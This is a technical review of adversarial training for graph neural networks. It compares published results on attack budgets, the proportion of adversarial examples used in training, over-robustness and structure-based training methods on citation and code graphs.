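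One possible explanation for LR-BCD training's disadvantage is that the attacks were unequally thorough. PR-BCD can make every change that LR-BCD can, so its strongest possible attack must be at least as harmful. But at a budget of 1%, PR-BCD left the ordinary GPRGNN with 64.8% accuracy and LR-BCD left it with 63.9%, so PR-BCD missed a more harmful graph. A fairer estimate under a global budget takes the lower of each model's accuracies under the two attacks. By this estimate, LR-BCD training changed GPRGNN's accuracy by −0.1 points at a budget of 1%, −0.9 at 2%, −0.6 at 5% and −1.9 at 10%. This correction shrinks the disadvantage at the smallest budget, but accuracy still doesn't improve.

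APPNP did better with LR-BCD training, which raised its accuracy by 5.6 points under LR-BCD attack at a 10% budget and by 3.5 points under PR-BCD, but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.4 points. An adversarially trained APPNP was the most robust model in the table at a 10% budget, so the advantage that learnable diffusion had on the citation networks did not hold here.

Gosch and colleagues write that adversarial training helps on OGB-arXiv in most cases. This holds across all the combinations of model, attack and budget taken together, but not for GPRGNN under PR-BCD. They suspect that the different structure of this large graph explains why fixed diffusion can be better at high budgets. The weak search during training may also matter, since a model can learn to withstand a 20-step attack and still be vulnerable to the much longer one used in the test. The lack of self-training is a less likely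 cause, since self-training mainly makes up for a shortage of labels. The training budget may also contribute. After LR-BCD training at ε = 10%, an attacker needed twice as many edge changes as after ordinary training to make GPRGNN perform worse than a features-only network.

### Graph transformers

Graph transformers let every node use information from every other node, so they need another way to account for the edges. They use position encodings, numbers that describe where a node is in the graph. Graphormer, one such model, learns a number for each shortest-path distance and adds it to the attention score of every pair of nodes at that distance. These learned numbers resemble GPRGNN's coefficients, but the attention scores also depend on the two nodes.

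*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* attacks five designs but adversarially trains only one of them, Graphormer, with a GCN as the baseline. The model classifies whole graphs that it hasn't seen before. Each graph is a tree of retweets, with a news story at the root and users at the other nodes, and the model has to decide whether the story is fake. The attacker can't change the original tree, but can attach users from other trees, as if they had retweeted the story too.

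With an attack budget of 10% of the edges, the accuracy of an undefended Graphormer fell from 98% to 38% on stories about celebrities and from 92% to 67% on political stories. Both results come from 50 test graphs.

Adversarial training made Graphormer much more robust on both datasets but hardly helped a GCN trained the same way, which ended up well behind. The paper shows these results in charts and does not quantify the gain. Three of its authors also worked on the 2023 study, and they interpret the result as support for the same explanation, that a model must be able to change how it combines nodes to learn from attacks. One transformer and two datasets are a narrow basis for this, especially as the political dataset has only 314 graphs, with a fifth used for training. The other four designs, SAN, GRIT, GPS and Polynormer, may respond differently.

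Their training loop is based on "free" adversarial training, a method from work on images. It processes the same batch of graphs several times, and each pass improves the attack by one step and then updates the weights, rather than running a complete attack before each update. Image models can use a single gradient computation for both steps, but here each step needs its own because the attack has a different loss function and works with partial edges, while the model trains on whole edges.

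Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training for two reasons. First, the program has to attack the graphs in a batch one at a time, so it needs at least 2B times as many model evaluations, where B is the number of graphs in the batch. With batches of 32 graphs, that is at least 64 times as many. The second reason is specific to transformers. Their position encodings are often among the most computationally demanding parts of the model, and ordinary training calculates them once in advance. Adversarial training has to recompute them for every altered graph at every step, because altering a graph changes its shortest paths. SAN and GPS use eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, which would also have to be recomputed.

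### An independent repetition

In 2025, Lee and Park repeated the inductive experiment on Cora as a baseline for a rival defence. They used most of the original training settings, including 20 attack steps and a training budget of 20%. The table compares their accuracy (%) with the original results under LR-BCD at ε = 25%. The adversarially trained models also used LR-BCD in training.

| Model | Study | Ordinary | Self-trained | Adversarially trained |
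| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | Gosch and colleagues | 47.9 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| GCN | Lee and Park | 51.2 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| APPNP | Gosch and colleagues | 55.1 | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| APPNP | Lee and Park | 56.4 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| GPRGNN | Gosch and colleagues | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| GPRGNN | Lee and Park | 55.6 | 60.2 | 64.8 |
| GAT | Gosch and colleagues | 36.2 | 39.1 | 54.4 |
| GAT | Lee and Park | 29.5 | 34.9 | 59.4 |

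Training on attacked graphs gave similar gains in both studies: 1 to 2 points for GCN and APPNP, a few points more for GPRGNN, and by far the most for GAT. The effect on clean accuracy was also similar. An adversarially trained GPRGNN scored 80.0% on the clean graph, 1.1 points less than a self-trained one.

GPRGNN's advantage over the other models was much smaller in Lee and Park's results than in the original study. The original study found a self-trained GPRGNN 10 points more robust than a self-trained GCN, but Lee and Park found no difference. After adversarial training with LR-BCD, GPRGNN led by 2 points in their results, compared with almost 12 in the original. Its lead was larger after training with PR-BCD, when GPRGNN reached 68.5% and the GCN reached 61.6%.

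The test attacks may account for part of this. Lee and Park tried eight loss functions and three block sizes, chose the settings that worked best against an adversarially trained GPRGNN, and used them on all the models they compared with their own defence. An attack tuned to GPRGNN would lower its scores more than those of the other models. Lee and Park also stood to benefit from a weak baseline, but if they had run the baselines carelessly, their results for the other three models would probably not have matched the original pattern so closely.

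The difference between the models was clearer under PR-BCD attacks with a 50% budget, twice the largest budget in the original tests on citation networks. GPRGNN kept 48.5% accuracy after PR-BCD training, compared with 36.8% after self-training alone. The GCN did slightly worse when trained with attacked graphs (34.6%) than without them (37.2%).

Other recent work doesn't test the same claim. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues is transductive and attacks one node at a time. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) proposes a new training method.

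## How many adversarial examples are needed?

Published answers range from 4% to 100%, but they are percentages of different things. In the most direct experiment, a GCN was most accurate when the proportion of adversarial examples was 4% or 6%. A program for finding security flaws in code performed best when about half of its training data was adversarial. Gosch and colleagues train only on attacked graphs after the first ten epochs. None of these figures is a safe default for a new model or dataset, so the practical answer is to test several amounts on a validation set.

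### Small proportions on citation networks

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Security*, raised the proportion of adversarial examples in a GCN's training data from 0 to 0.10 and averaged ten runs at each step. They revised the paper in May 2025 and renamed it *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*. The two versions report different results. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

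| Version | Dataset | No adversarial examples | Best result | At a proportion of 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Cora | 74.45 | 74.99 (at 0.06) | 74.80 |
| 2024 | Citeseer | 64.79 | 65.16 (at 0.06) | 65.11 |
| 2024 | PubMed | 81.04 | 81.59 (at 0.06) | 81.41 |
| 2025 | Cora | 68.65 | 69.13 (at 0.04) | 64.90 |
| 2025 | PubMed | 73.66 | 77.26 (at 0.06) | 67.26 |

The revision also covers Citeseer and Amazon Photo, and accuracy again peaks at 0.04 or 0.06.

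A small proportion of adversarial examples helps in both versions, but the results beyond the peak differ. In the 2024 version, a GCN trained with a proportion of 0.10 still did slightly better on all three networks than one trained with none. In the 2025 version, it did 3.8 points worse on Cora and 6.4 points worse on PubMed. The warning against using too many therefore depends on the revised figures.

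The gains in the table are about half a point or less, except on PubMed in 2025. Wu and colleagues use the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 papers, so the revised gain of 0.48 points is at most 12 papers. The results have no error bars, but the 2024 version allows two rough checks on the noise.

The shape of the curves is one sign that the small gains in the 2024 results were probably real. On all three datasets, the curve rises to a single peak and then falls. Six random numbers follow that pattern in only 32 of their 720 possible orders, or about 4% of the time. If the runs were independent, all three curves would do so by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

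The other check compares the 2024 version's two separate measurements of a GCN's accuracy on six artificial graphs without any attack. The two averages agree to within 0.15 points on five graphs but differ by 1.1 points on the sixth, so a single difference of half a point, like the one on Cora in the revision, could be noise.

Wu and colleagues also don't name the attack used on the GCN, and their other results don't show which it was. The starting values in the table must be accuracies under attack, because they are about 5 points lower than an ordinary GCN's accuracies on the clean graphs in the revised paper, which are 73.5% on Cora and 78.2% on PubMed. Most of the other results use Mettack, a poisoning attack that estimates how each edge change would affect the model after retraining. The starting value for Cora, 68.65%, lies between the GCN's accuracies under Mettack at budgets of 6%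 and 8%, and the value for PubMed, 73.66%, lies between those at 8% and 10%. The results for Nettack and random changes match even less closely.

The paper also doesn't say what the 4% is a proportion of. On Cora, it could mean about 200 edges, about 100 of the 2,485 nodes, or ten training nodes if the GCN trained on a tenth of the network, as it did in one of the paper's other experiments. These would be very different amounts of adversarial training. Anyone who wants to copy the 4% would have to take the definition from the paper's linked code, GraphRE.

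Even if the unit were clear, the result would be a weak guide to evasion attacks, because the study concerns poisoning. The GCN trains on a graph that the attacker has already altered, so its training data contains harmful changes even when the stated proportion is zero. If the added examples are further false edges in the same graph, they may add to the attack's damage. That would help explain the steep fall on PubMed, where accuracy drops by 10 points as the proportion goes from 0.06 to 0.10. Mettack lowers an ordinary GCN's accuracy there by only 4.9 points when it changes 10% of the edges. Wu and colleagues attribute the peak to more diverse training patterns and the decline to noise.

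### Attacked and clean nodes in the same graph

An older experiment has a clear unit. In 2019, Wang and colleagues varied how many nodes they attacked in each round of training on Cora, and how many they drew as clean examples. They then attacked the trained GCN, with 100 edge changes against each group of 100 target nodes. The table gives the accuracy on the targets in per cent:

| | 100 clean nodes | 200 clean nodes | 300 clean nodes | 400 clean nodes |
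| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 attacked nodes | 63.4 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| 200 attacked nodes | 52.2 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 55.0 |

All eight mixes did better than an ordinary GCN (40.8%) and random edge deletion (47.4%). The test was transductive and the method uses pseudo-labels, so some of this gain may come from self-training.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the number of attacked nodes affected accuracy more than their share of the sample did. With half the sampled nodes attacked, accuracy was 63.4% when 100 nodes were attacked and 54.0% when 200 were. With a third attacked, it was 69.2% and 55.0%. For any number of clean nodes, attacking 200 instead of 100 lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that too large a portion of adversarial examples lowers accuracy, but the portion can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when the portion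 stayed the same.

This may be because all the nodes are in one graph. An attack on 200 nodes alters more of that graph than an attack on 100, and the changes also reach nodes that the attack didn't target. Adding clean nodes to the training objective doesn't restore their original neighbourhoods.

The share of attacked nodes also depends on which nodes count as training data. Each update includes the labelled nodes as well as the two sampled groups, and Wang and colleagues used 15% of Cora, or about 406 nodes, as labelled data. If the groups don't overlap, the 100 attacked nodes in the best mix are a third of the sampled nodes but only 14% of all 706 nodes in the update.

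The best mix's lead over the others is probably exaggerated. Its result, 69.2%, is 6 points above the next best, although the settings on either side differ from it by only 100 clean nodes. This is also the headline result for Cora, so Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen the mix using the same targets as in the final test. If eight settings are equally good and their measurements have independent errors, the one that scores highest will on average look 1.4 standard errors better than it is.

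### When more examples keep helping

Much larger amounts of adversarial data can help when each training example is a separate graph. Rath, Qi and colleagues (*NATGVD*, 2025) tested adversarial training on ReGVD, which looks for security flaws in source code. ReGVD converts each function of a program into a graph and classifies the whole graph as vulnerable or safe. The attacker changes a vulnerable function's graph without changing what the function does, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop.

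The experiment started with 400 vulnerable functions that ReGVD had detected. Rath and colleagues set aside 40 for testing and generated 24,835 rewritten versions of the other 360, or about 69 versions of each. They then added more and more of these to the original training set of 21,854 functions and retrained the detector.

Without adversarial examples in the training set, 47.5% of the test functions could escape detection after rewriting. The rate was lowest, at 7.5%, when the training set included 85% of the available adversarial examples.

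The 85% is a share of the examples that the researchers had prepared. In terms of the training data, it means that the set grew from 21,854 functions to 42,963, so the adversarial share was

$$\frac{42{,}963 - 21{,}854}{42{,}963} = \frac{21{,}109}{42{,}963} \approx 49\%$$

This is close to the half-and-half mix that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio chose for images in 2016, but two such different cases are not enough to support a general rule.

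The improvement is convincing. The evasion rate fell from 47.5% (19 of 40 functions) to 7.5% (3 of 40), and the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 32% to 64% and 2% to 20%, don't overlap. But 40 functions are too few to determine the best number of adversarial examples. If one more function had evaded detection, the lower rate would have been 10%, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the last 15% of the examples do any harm.

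A detector can also have a low evasion rate because it labels more functions as vulnerable, including safe ones. The added examples could cause this, since they are all vulnerable functions and change the balance between the two classes as well as the detector's exposure to attacks. Rath and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the retrained detector, so their result could reflect either better recognition of rewritten code or a greater tendency to label any function as vulnerable. A control could replace the adversarial examples with the same number of ordinary vulnerable functions, either new or repeated from the training set.

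Generating the 24,835 examples would take a little over five minutes at the speed recorded in a separate measurement, where the attack produced 28,828 versions of 178 functions in 371 seconds, or about 78 per second. Most of the extra work comes afterward, because every rewritten function needs a graph and initial features before training can start, and each pass through the enlarged dataset processes almost twice as many functions. Rath and colleagues warn that this overhead may be significant, but they don't measure it.

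ReGVD could use so many examples because each function has its own graph, so rewriting one leaves the others unchanged. The rewritten function's label also remains correct because the code still has the same flaw. In the Cora citation network, where the GCN did worse with 200 attacked nodes than with 100, a false edge changes the input for many nodes at once, and enough false edges can leave a node with a neighbourhood that no longer fits its label.

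### Training only on attacked graphs

Gosch and colleagues use an even larger share, with 100% adversarial examples after the warm-up. They chose this share without comparing it with smaller ones, so it may not be the best. However, it raised robust accuracy on the small citation networks with little loss of clean accuracy, so neither 4% nor 10% can be a general upper limit.

An attacked graph still contains a lot of clean data. With a budget of 20%, an attack on the Citeseer graph could add or remove 733 edges. Each change affects two nodes, so at most 1,466 of the 2,110 nodes gain or lose an edge, and at least 644 (31%) keep exactly the same neighbours. The predictions for those 644 may still change, because the model also uses information from more distant nodes.

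Training on "100%" adversarial examples is less extreme than it sounds, because each attack starts from the clean graph. A node that loses a neighbour in one epoch may have its original edges back in the next, whereas a fixed training set repeats the same altered examples in every epoch.

Early stopping determines how many attacked graphs a run uses, but it doesn't show what the extra attacked graphs contributed, because a run that uses more of them also makes more weight updates.

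### More edges per graph

More attacked graphs and more changes per graph have different effects. In the averaging example, if the attacker adds k false edges to nodes at −4, the neighbours' mean score becomes (2 − 4k)/(2 + k). With a weight of w on the node's own score, the prediction is correct only if

$$w + (1-w)\,\frac{2-4k}{2+k} > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 0.8 - \frac{0.4}{k}$$

With one false edge, w must exceed 0.4. A thousand attacked graphs with this false edge impose the same condition, so once the model satisfies it, further copies don't require any change in w. A graph with two false edges requires w to exceed 0.6, and a graph with four requires it to exceed 0.7.

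A real model has many weights, and different attacked graphs impose different conditions on them, so the model needs more than one attacked graph to learn to withstand attacks of a given budget. But more graphs can't make up for a budget that is too small. For example, a model with w = 0.5 withstands every attack that adds one such edge but fails when the attacker adds a second.

Xu and colleagues' 2019 tests on Cora fit this pattern, since the GCN trained at the same budget as the attack always did best. The tests were transductive, but they are still the clearest comparison of training budgets on a small network.

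Gosch and colleagues varied the training budget in an inductive setting on OGB-arXiv, using the GPRGNN model and LR-BCD attacks. Training at ε = 10% doubled the number of edge changes needed to push accuracy below that of a features-only network, at which point a user would do better to ignore the graph.

The doubling is compatible with the modest accuracy gains reported above for training at 5%, because at high budgets a small difference in accuracy corresponds to many edges. An ordinarily trained GPRGNN loses 11.2 points of accuracy as the attacker's budget rises from 0 to 2%, but only another 8.4 points as it rises from 2% to 10%, or about one point for each extra 1% of the edges. If adversarial training raises accuracy in this higher range by 3 points, the attacker needs a budget about 3 percentage points larger to reduce accuracy to the same level. The doubling applies only to LR-BCD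 attacks, and it may not extend to attacks without local budgets, given GPRGNN's losses under PR-BCD after training at 5%.

A budget that works on one graph may be unsuitable for another. One per cent of the edges in OGB-arXiv is about 11,700 edges, more than twice the total in Cora. Gosch and colleagues note that attacks of this size are already very effective.

The need to keep labels correct limits how many changes an adversarial example can contain. Gosch and colleagues cite their earlier work on artificial graphs, in which making more changes at a node than it originally had edges usually altered the meaning of the graph around it. When that happens, training with the old label teaches the model a wrong answer.

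### Why 4%, 85% and 100% are compatible

The published figures look contradictory only if they refer to the same quantity:

| Study | Best or chosen amount | What the figure measures | Adversarial share of the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | 4% or 6% | a proportion of adversarial examples, in an unstated unit | unclear |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 attacked and 200 clean nodes | nodes sampled in each round | 33%, or about 14% with the labelled nodes |
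| Rath and colleagues | 85% | the part of 24,835 prepared examples that they used | 49% |
| Gosch and colleagues | 100% | weight updates on attacked graphs after the warm-up | 100% |

Some of the figures are closer when expressed as a share of the training data, but real differences remain. The code detector's adversarial examples were separate graphs with reliable labels, and they stayed the same throughout training. In the adversarial training loop, each attacked graph is used for a single update and then replaced by the next. Wu and colleagues trained a GCN under a poisoning attack, so the rest of its training data was already contaminated.

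To reproduce a result, a reader needs to know the edge budget, the number of updates and the attack steps per graph, as well as the share of adversarial examples.

The number of adversarial examples needed may also depend on model size, so an amount chosen for a two-layer GCN may not suit a larger model. Wu and colleagues compared GCNs with two, three and four layers under a 5% Mettack attack. When they trained on a tenth of Cora, accuracy rose and then fell as they added layers. When they enlarged the training set along with the model, the deeper GCNs did better on all four datasets. The extra data were ordinary examples, so this is only indirect evidence that a larger model can use more adversarial ones.

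### Finding the right amount on a validation set

The search needs a fixed test before it needs a list of amounts. The user first decides which attack and budget the model should withstand, and how much clean accuracy they can afford to lose. For an evasion attack on new nodes, the validation nodes should be absent from the training graph. The search can then proceed as follows:

1. Choose one quantity to vary and hold the others constant. For the adversarial share, 0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% are enough for a first round.
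2. Train a model for each amount, with the same architecture and the same number of weight updates. If the method uses self-training, the model with a share of 0 should use it too.
3. Attack each trained model separately on the validation nodes, with the same attack and budget for all of them.
4. Repeat the process on several splits or with several random starts, and record both clean and robust accuracy.
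5. Discard the amounts that lose too much clean accuracy. Among the rest, take the smallest amount whose robust accuracy is within about one standard error of the best.
6. Attack the chosen model once on the test nodes.

The share is easy to vary in the training loop if each update combines the error on the clean graph G with the error on the attacked graph $\tilde{G}$:

$$L = (1-\rho)\,\ell\left(f_\theta(G), y\right) + \rho\,\ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G}), y\right)$$

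Here ρ is the adversarial share. Setting ρ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives the training loop of Gosch and colleagues after its warm-up. Intermediate values add one forward and one backward pass per epoch, a small increase over the 41 of each that the loop already needs.

To vary the number of attacked graphs without changing the length of training, the program can attack the model at every fifth update and reuse the result for the four updates in between. A run of 2,990 updates then uses 598 attacked graphs instead of 2,990. If robust accuracy stays the same, the other 2,392 were unnecessary.

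Step 3 requires a new attack on each model, just as Mujkanovic and colleagues needed adaptive attacks to expose weak defences. If the user saves the validation graph altered by an attack on the ordinary model and reuses it to test the others, they may do well and still have weaknesses of their own, because the graph contains the changes that harm the ordinary model most.

The attack used for early stopping isn't suitable for this comparison either. It uses the training budget, so a model trained at 5% is validated against a weaker attack than one trained at 20%, and its lower validation error could reflect the easier test. Using the same attack and budget for every model, preferably with many more than the 20 steps used in training, removes this problem.

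Small validation sets limit how precisely anyone can choose. Suppose that exactly one of two models is right on 5% of the nodes, and that they agree in being right or wrong on the rest. With n validation nodes, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.05/n}$. For a difference of half a point to be twice its standard error,

$$n = \frac{0.05}{0.0025^2} = 8{,}000$$

Cora has 2,708 nodes, and the inductive split uses 140 of them for validation, so the smallest difference that meets this standard is almost 4 points. Three independent splits reduce it to a little over 2 points. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the calculation treats nodes as independent even though one edge change can affect many of them. A search on Cora can show whether adversarial training helps substantially, but it can't be used to choose reliably between 4% and 6%.

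Larger networks allow finer comparisons, but each comparison takes longer. On OGB-arXiv, testing five amounts of adversarial examples with three random starts each would require 15 training runs. At 10 seconds per epoch, these would take about five days if they all reached 3,000 epochs, or about nine hours if they all stopped as early as possible. A user can save time by starting with 0%, 50% and 100% and adding intermediate values only if the differences are larger than the standard errors.

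## Which adversarial examples are worth training on?

A good adversarial example misleads the model but leaves the right answer unchanged. The most damaging graph within a budget often changes the right answer too, because an attack limited only by a global budget can replace a node's whole neighbourhood. Training on that graph with the old label makes the model rely less on edges in general. Limiting the changes at each node reduces the problem. Some experiments suggest that it also helps to choose graphs by their structure instead of the damage they do, but the evidence for this is weaker.

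### When an attack changes the right answer

Gosch and colleagues point out that a budget of 5% on Cora-ML allows 798 edge changes, although the average node has 5.68 edges. The 798 seems to count each edge once in each direction, since their budget formula gives 399. Replacing both neighbours of a node that has two edges takes four changes, so 399 changes are still enough to do this to 99 such nodes. With the 20% budget they use in training, an attack could do this to 399 nodes, or one in seven.

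A false citation doesn't change a paper's topic. But the model's only inputs are features and edges, so it can't distinguish a forged neighbourhood from a genuine one. If most papers that genuinely have such a neighbourhood belong to another class, a model that keeps the original label after the attack will also misclassify those papers.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise with a reference classifier g, which gives the right answer for any graph. Suppose a model f agrees with g about a node on the clean graph, and then an attacker alters the graph.

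- If g keeps its answer and f changes, the altered graph is an **adversarial example**.
- If g changes its answer and f doesn't, the altered graph is an **over-robust example**.

A model that puts every node in the same class has no adversarial examples, so it scores as perfectly robust on the usual measures. But it is over-robust, because its prediction stays the same even when a perturbation changes a node's correct class.

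Nobody has a perfect reference classifier for a real citation network. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues therefore generated artificial networks with two classes, for which they could calculate the most likely class of a new node. Features vary around a mean of μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class. Two nodes share an edge with probability p if they belong to the same class and q if they don't. For classes of equal size and features with a variance of 1, the log-odds that a new node is positive are approximately

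$$2\mu \cdot x + (e_+ - e_-)\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

where x is the node's features and $e_+$ and $e_-$ are its numbers of positive and negative neighbours.

The edge probabilities fitted to Cora are p = 0.63% within a class and q = 0.15% between classes, so each edge shifts the log-odds by ln 4.2, or about 1.44, towards the neighbour's class. At the feature strength used, the features of an average positive node contribute 1.13. If that node has two positive neighbours, its log-odds are about 4.0. Two false edges to negative nodes lower them to 1.13, and a third lowers them to −0.31, which makes the negative class more likely. Deleting a true neighbour has the same effect as adding a false one. For an average node whose neighbours all share its class, the right answer therefore changes once the attacker makes more changes than the node originally had edges.

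In the experiments, for most nodes, the correct answer changed in a large fraction of the graphs in common perturbation sets. Every GNN tested was over-robust, meaning that it sometimes kept its prediction after the correct answer had changed. This accounted for a considerable part of the robustness found with the usual measures. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues saw similar patterns on real networks, where the reference for the correct answer is less certain.

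They also prove that a classifier can be both as accurate and as robust as possible on a newly added node. If the most accurate classifier is used as its own reference, it has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because its predictions always match the reference. The proof doesn't show that training will produce this classifier, but it suggests that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy that Lee and Park describe comes at least partly from keeping the old label after the correct label has changed.

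Gosch, Sturm and colleagues significantly reduced over-robustness at prediction time by adding label propagation to a GNN. A GCN uses the known labels only in training, whereas label propagation spreads them along the edges when it makes predictions. The combined method starts the propagation from the known labels where they exist and from the GNN's predictions elsewhere. It did not lower test accuracy or robustness to true adversarial examples.

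### The cost of distrusting edges

The averaging example shows how a bad training graph can harm nodes that nobody attacked. Suppose an attack replaces all the neighbours of a node at +1 with nodes at −4. With a weight of w on the node's own score, the model keeps the old label only if

$$w - 4(1-w) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 0.8$$

The other node in the example has a misleading score of −0.5, while its neighbours average +1. With equal weights, the result is −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25, which is correct. With a weight of 0.8 on the node's own score and 0.2 on its neighbours' average, the result is −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, which is wrong. The error occurs because the model has learned to discount the true edges, which were the only good evidence of this node's class.

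Damaging attacks tend to hit the nodes where this problem is worst. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, estimate the strength of a false edge between a target u and another node v as

$$\frac{\mathrm{DIS}(u,v)}{\sqrt{(n_u+1)(n_v+1)}}$$

Here DIS measures how much the model's outputs for the two nodes differ, and $n_u$ and $n_v$ count each node's neighbours plus the node itself. If v has one neighbour, the multiplier on DIS is 0.29 for a target with two neighbours and 0.17 for a target with nine. So nodes with few edges are the easiest to flip, and their correct class also changes after the fewest edits. But the formula measures damage to a trained model, and Fang and colleagues derived it for networks where linked nodes mostly share a class.

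### What local budgets change

The table applies LR-BCD's usual local budget, half a node's edges rounded down, to nodes at +1 whose true neighbours are also at +1, with false neighbours at −4:

| Edges at the node | Local budget | Weight needed on the node's own score | Changes needed to replace every neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | any | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | above 0.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | above 0.4 | 20 |

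An attack does the most harm when it uses its whole local budget to add false edges. Even then, at least two-thirds of the node's neighbours are genuine, and a weight just above 0.4 is always enough, whatever the number of edges. With any weight between 0.4 and 2/3, the model therefore withstands these attacks and still correctly classifies the node with misleading features. If the attack replaces every neighbour, the weight must exceed 0.8 in all three cases.

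The rule doesn't keep every label correct. In the artificial networks, the contribution of a positive node's features has a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If such a node has two positive neighbours, a single change alters its correct label whenever its features contribute less than −1.44, which happens for about 4% of these nodes.

Local budgets also affect what real models learn. On all four small citation networks, GPRGNN used the graph more after LR-BCD training than after PR-BCD training. PR-BCD training left its coefficients for odd distances close to zero. Gosch and colleagues illustrate the difference on Karate Club, a small friendship network, where the model trained without local budgets gave almost no weight to the links between members.

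They found the same contrast when treating the trained models as filters. An ordinary GPRGNN is a low-pass filter, which smooths differences between linked nodes. PR-BCD training turned it into a high-pass filter, which emphasizes those differences, while LR-BCD training largely preserved the original behaviour. The coefficients after PR-BCD training resembled those GPRGNN's developers had found on graphs whose edges carry no useful information.

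It would be an exaggeration to conclude that the PR-BCD-trained models ignored the edges of citation networks. On Cora, a PR-BCD attack with a 25% budget lowered such a model's accuracy from 79.9% to 66.3%, and a model that ignored edges would have lost nothing. Coefficients near zero for odd distances don't remove direct neighbours either, because GPRGNN adds an edge from each node to itself. Leaving out the normalisation, two steps give

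$$(A+I)^2 = A^2 + 2A + I$$

and the term 2A brings in the direct neighbours.

The accuracy results also support local budgets less strongly than the coefficients do. Under LR-BCD attacks at a 25% budget, GPRGNN was 1.6 to 2.3 points more accurate after PR-BCD training than after LR-BCD training on Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed, but 1.6 points less accurate on Citeseer. Most of these differences are no larger than the standard errors. LR-BCD training gave higher clean accuracy, as reported earlier, but the gain exceeded about one point only on Cora. The harmful effects of training on overly strong attacks are thus visible in the trained models, but they reduce accuracy less than the averaging example might suggest.

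### How the loss function can limit the harm

The tanh margin loss in the training loop may be one reason why the cost is small. Let m be the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong class leads the true class. The slope of the loss determines how strongly the node affects the next weight update:

| Lead of the wrong class (m) | Slope of tanh margin loss | Slope of cross-entropy, two classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
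| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

If an attack has changed a node's neighbourhood so much that the wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's by 3, the node has almost no influence on training with the tanh margin loss but nearly the maximum influence with cross-entropy.

The drawback is that the tanh margin loss gives almost no weight to any node the model gets badly wrong, whether the attack has ruined the node's neighbourhood or produced a difficult example whose right answer hasn't changed. Measuring the net effect would require training the same model on the same kind of attack with each loss.

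### Choosing graphs by their energy

A different approach is to look for structural signs of an attack and train on graphs that show them. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (December 2024), Liu, Liang and colleagues propose AT-GSE, a method of this kind based on the singular values of the adjacency matrix. Each singular value measures how strongly one of the matrix's independent patterns contributes to it.

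Graph subspace energy is the sum of the singular values in a chosen range:

$$\mathrm{GSE}(A) = \sum_{i=k_1+1}^{k_2} \sigma_i(A)$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, $\sigma_2$ the next largest, and so on. In a graph of four nodes with two separate edges, all four singular values are 1 and their sum is 4. If the two edges share a node, the singular values are √2, √2, 0 and 0, and the sum falls to about 2.83. With the same number of edges, energy is higher when the edges have less structure in common.

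Liu and colleagues found that the energy of Cora and Citeseer rose as attacks changed more edges. Part of this rise may come simply from having more edges. The squares of all the singular values add up to twice the number of edges, so an attack that mostly adds edges raises this sum whether or not the edges are harmful.

AT-GSE searches for a graph that has both a high model error and a high energy. After a warm-up on the clean graph, it makes each training graph as follows:

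1. Take a gradient step on the adjacency matrix that raises the model's error.
2. Split the matrix into its singular values and the patterns that go with them.
3. Keep the largest $k_1$ singular values, add a constant α to the next ones up to $k_2$, and drop the rest.
4. Rebuild the matrix from these values, then repeat from step 1 until the search ends.

The model then trains on the result. To choose α, Liu and colleagues use a theorem that bounds how far a given number of edge changes can move the singular values. It suggests α should be at most $\sqrt{\Delta/n}$ for a budget of Δ changes in a graph of n nodes. With 733 changes on Citeseer's 2,110 nodes, the limit is about 0.59.

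Rebuilding the matrix generally produces fractional values for many pairs of nodes. The published algorithm neither rounds these values to whole edges nor checks the edge budget, so the model may train on graphs that no attacker could produce.

The full calculation is also slow and needs a lot of memory. On a random graph of 1,000 nodes it took 3.9 seconds per epoch, and on PubMed it ran out of memory on a 40 GB GPU. Liu and colleagues offer two approximations. Randomized SVD, which estimates the singular values from a smaller matrix, took 0.1 seconds. The Nyström method, which rebuilds the adjacency matrix from a random sample of its columns and multiplies the result by a constant, took 0.05 seconds.

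The next table compares the Nyström version with earlier adversarial training in the inductive setting. All the models are GPRGNN, and the test attacks have a 25% budget. "Earlier" is the better result from training on LR-BCD or PR-BCD attacks. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Dataset | LR-BCD test: earlier | LR-BCD test: AT-GSE | PR-BCD test: earlier | PR-BCD test: AT-GSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
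| Cora | 69.6 | 73.2 | 67.6 | 76.3 |
| Citeseer | 66.0 | 68.6 | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Cora-ML | 68.9 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 73.8 |
| PubMed | 69.3 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| WikiCS | 61.9 | 61.5 | 63.4 | 61.5 |

On the three small networks, AT-GSE gained 3 to 4 points under LR-BCD and 9 to 10 under PR-BCD. The advantage nearly disappeared on PubMed and reversed on WikiCS. On all five networks, clean accuracy was 2 to 6 points higher than with ordinary training.

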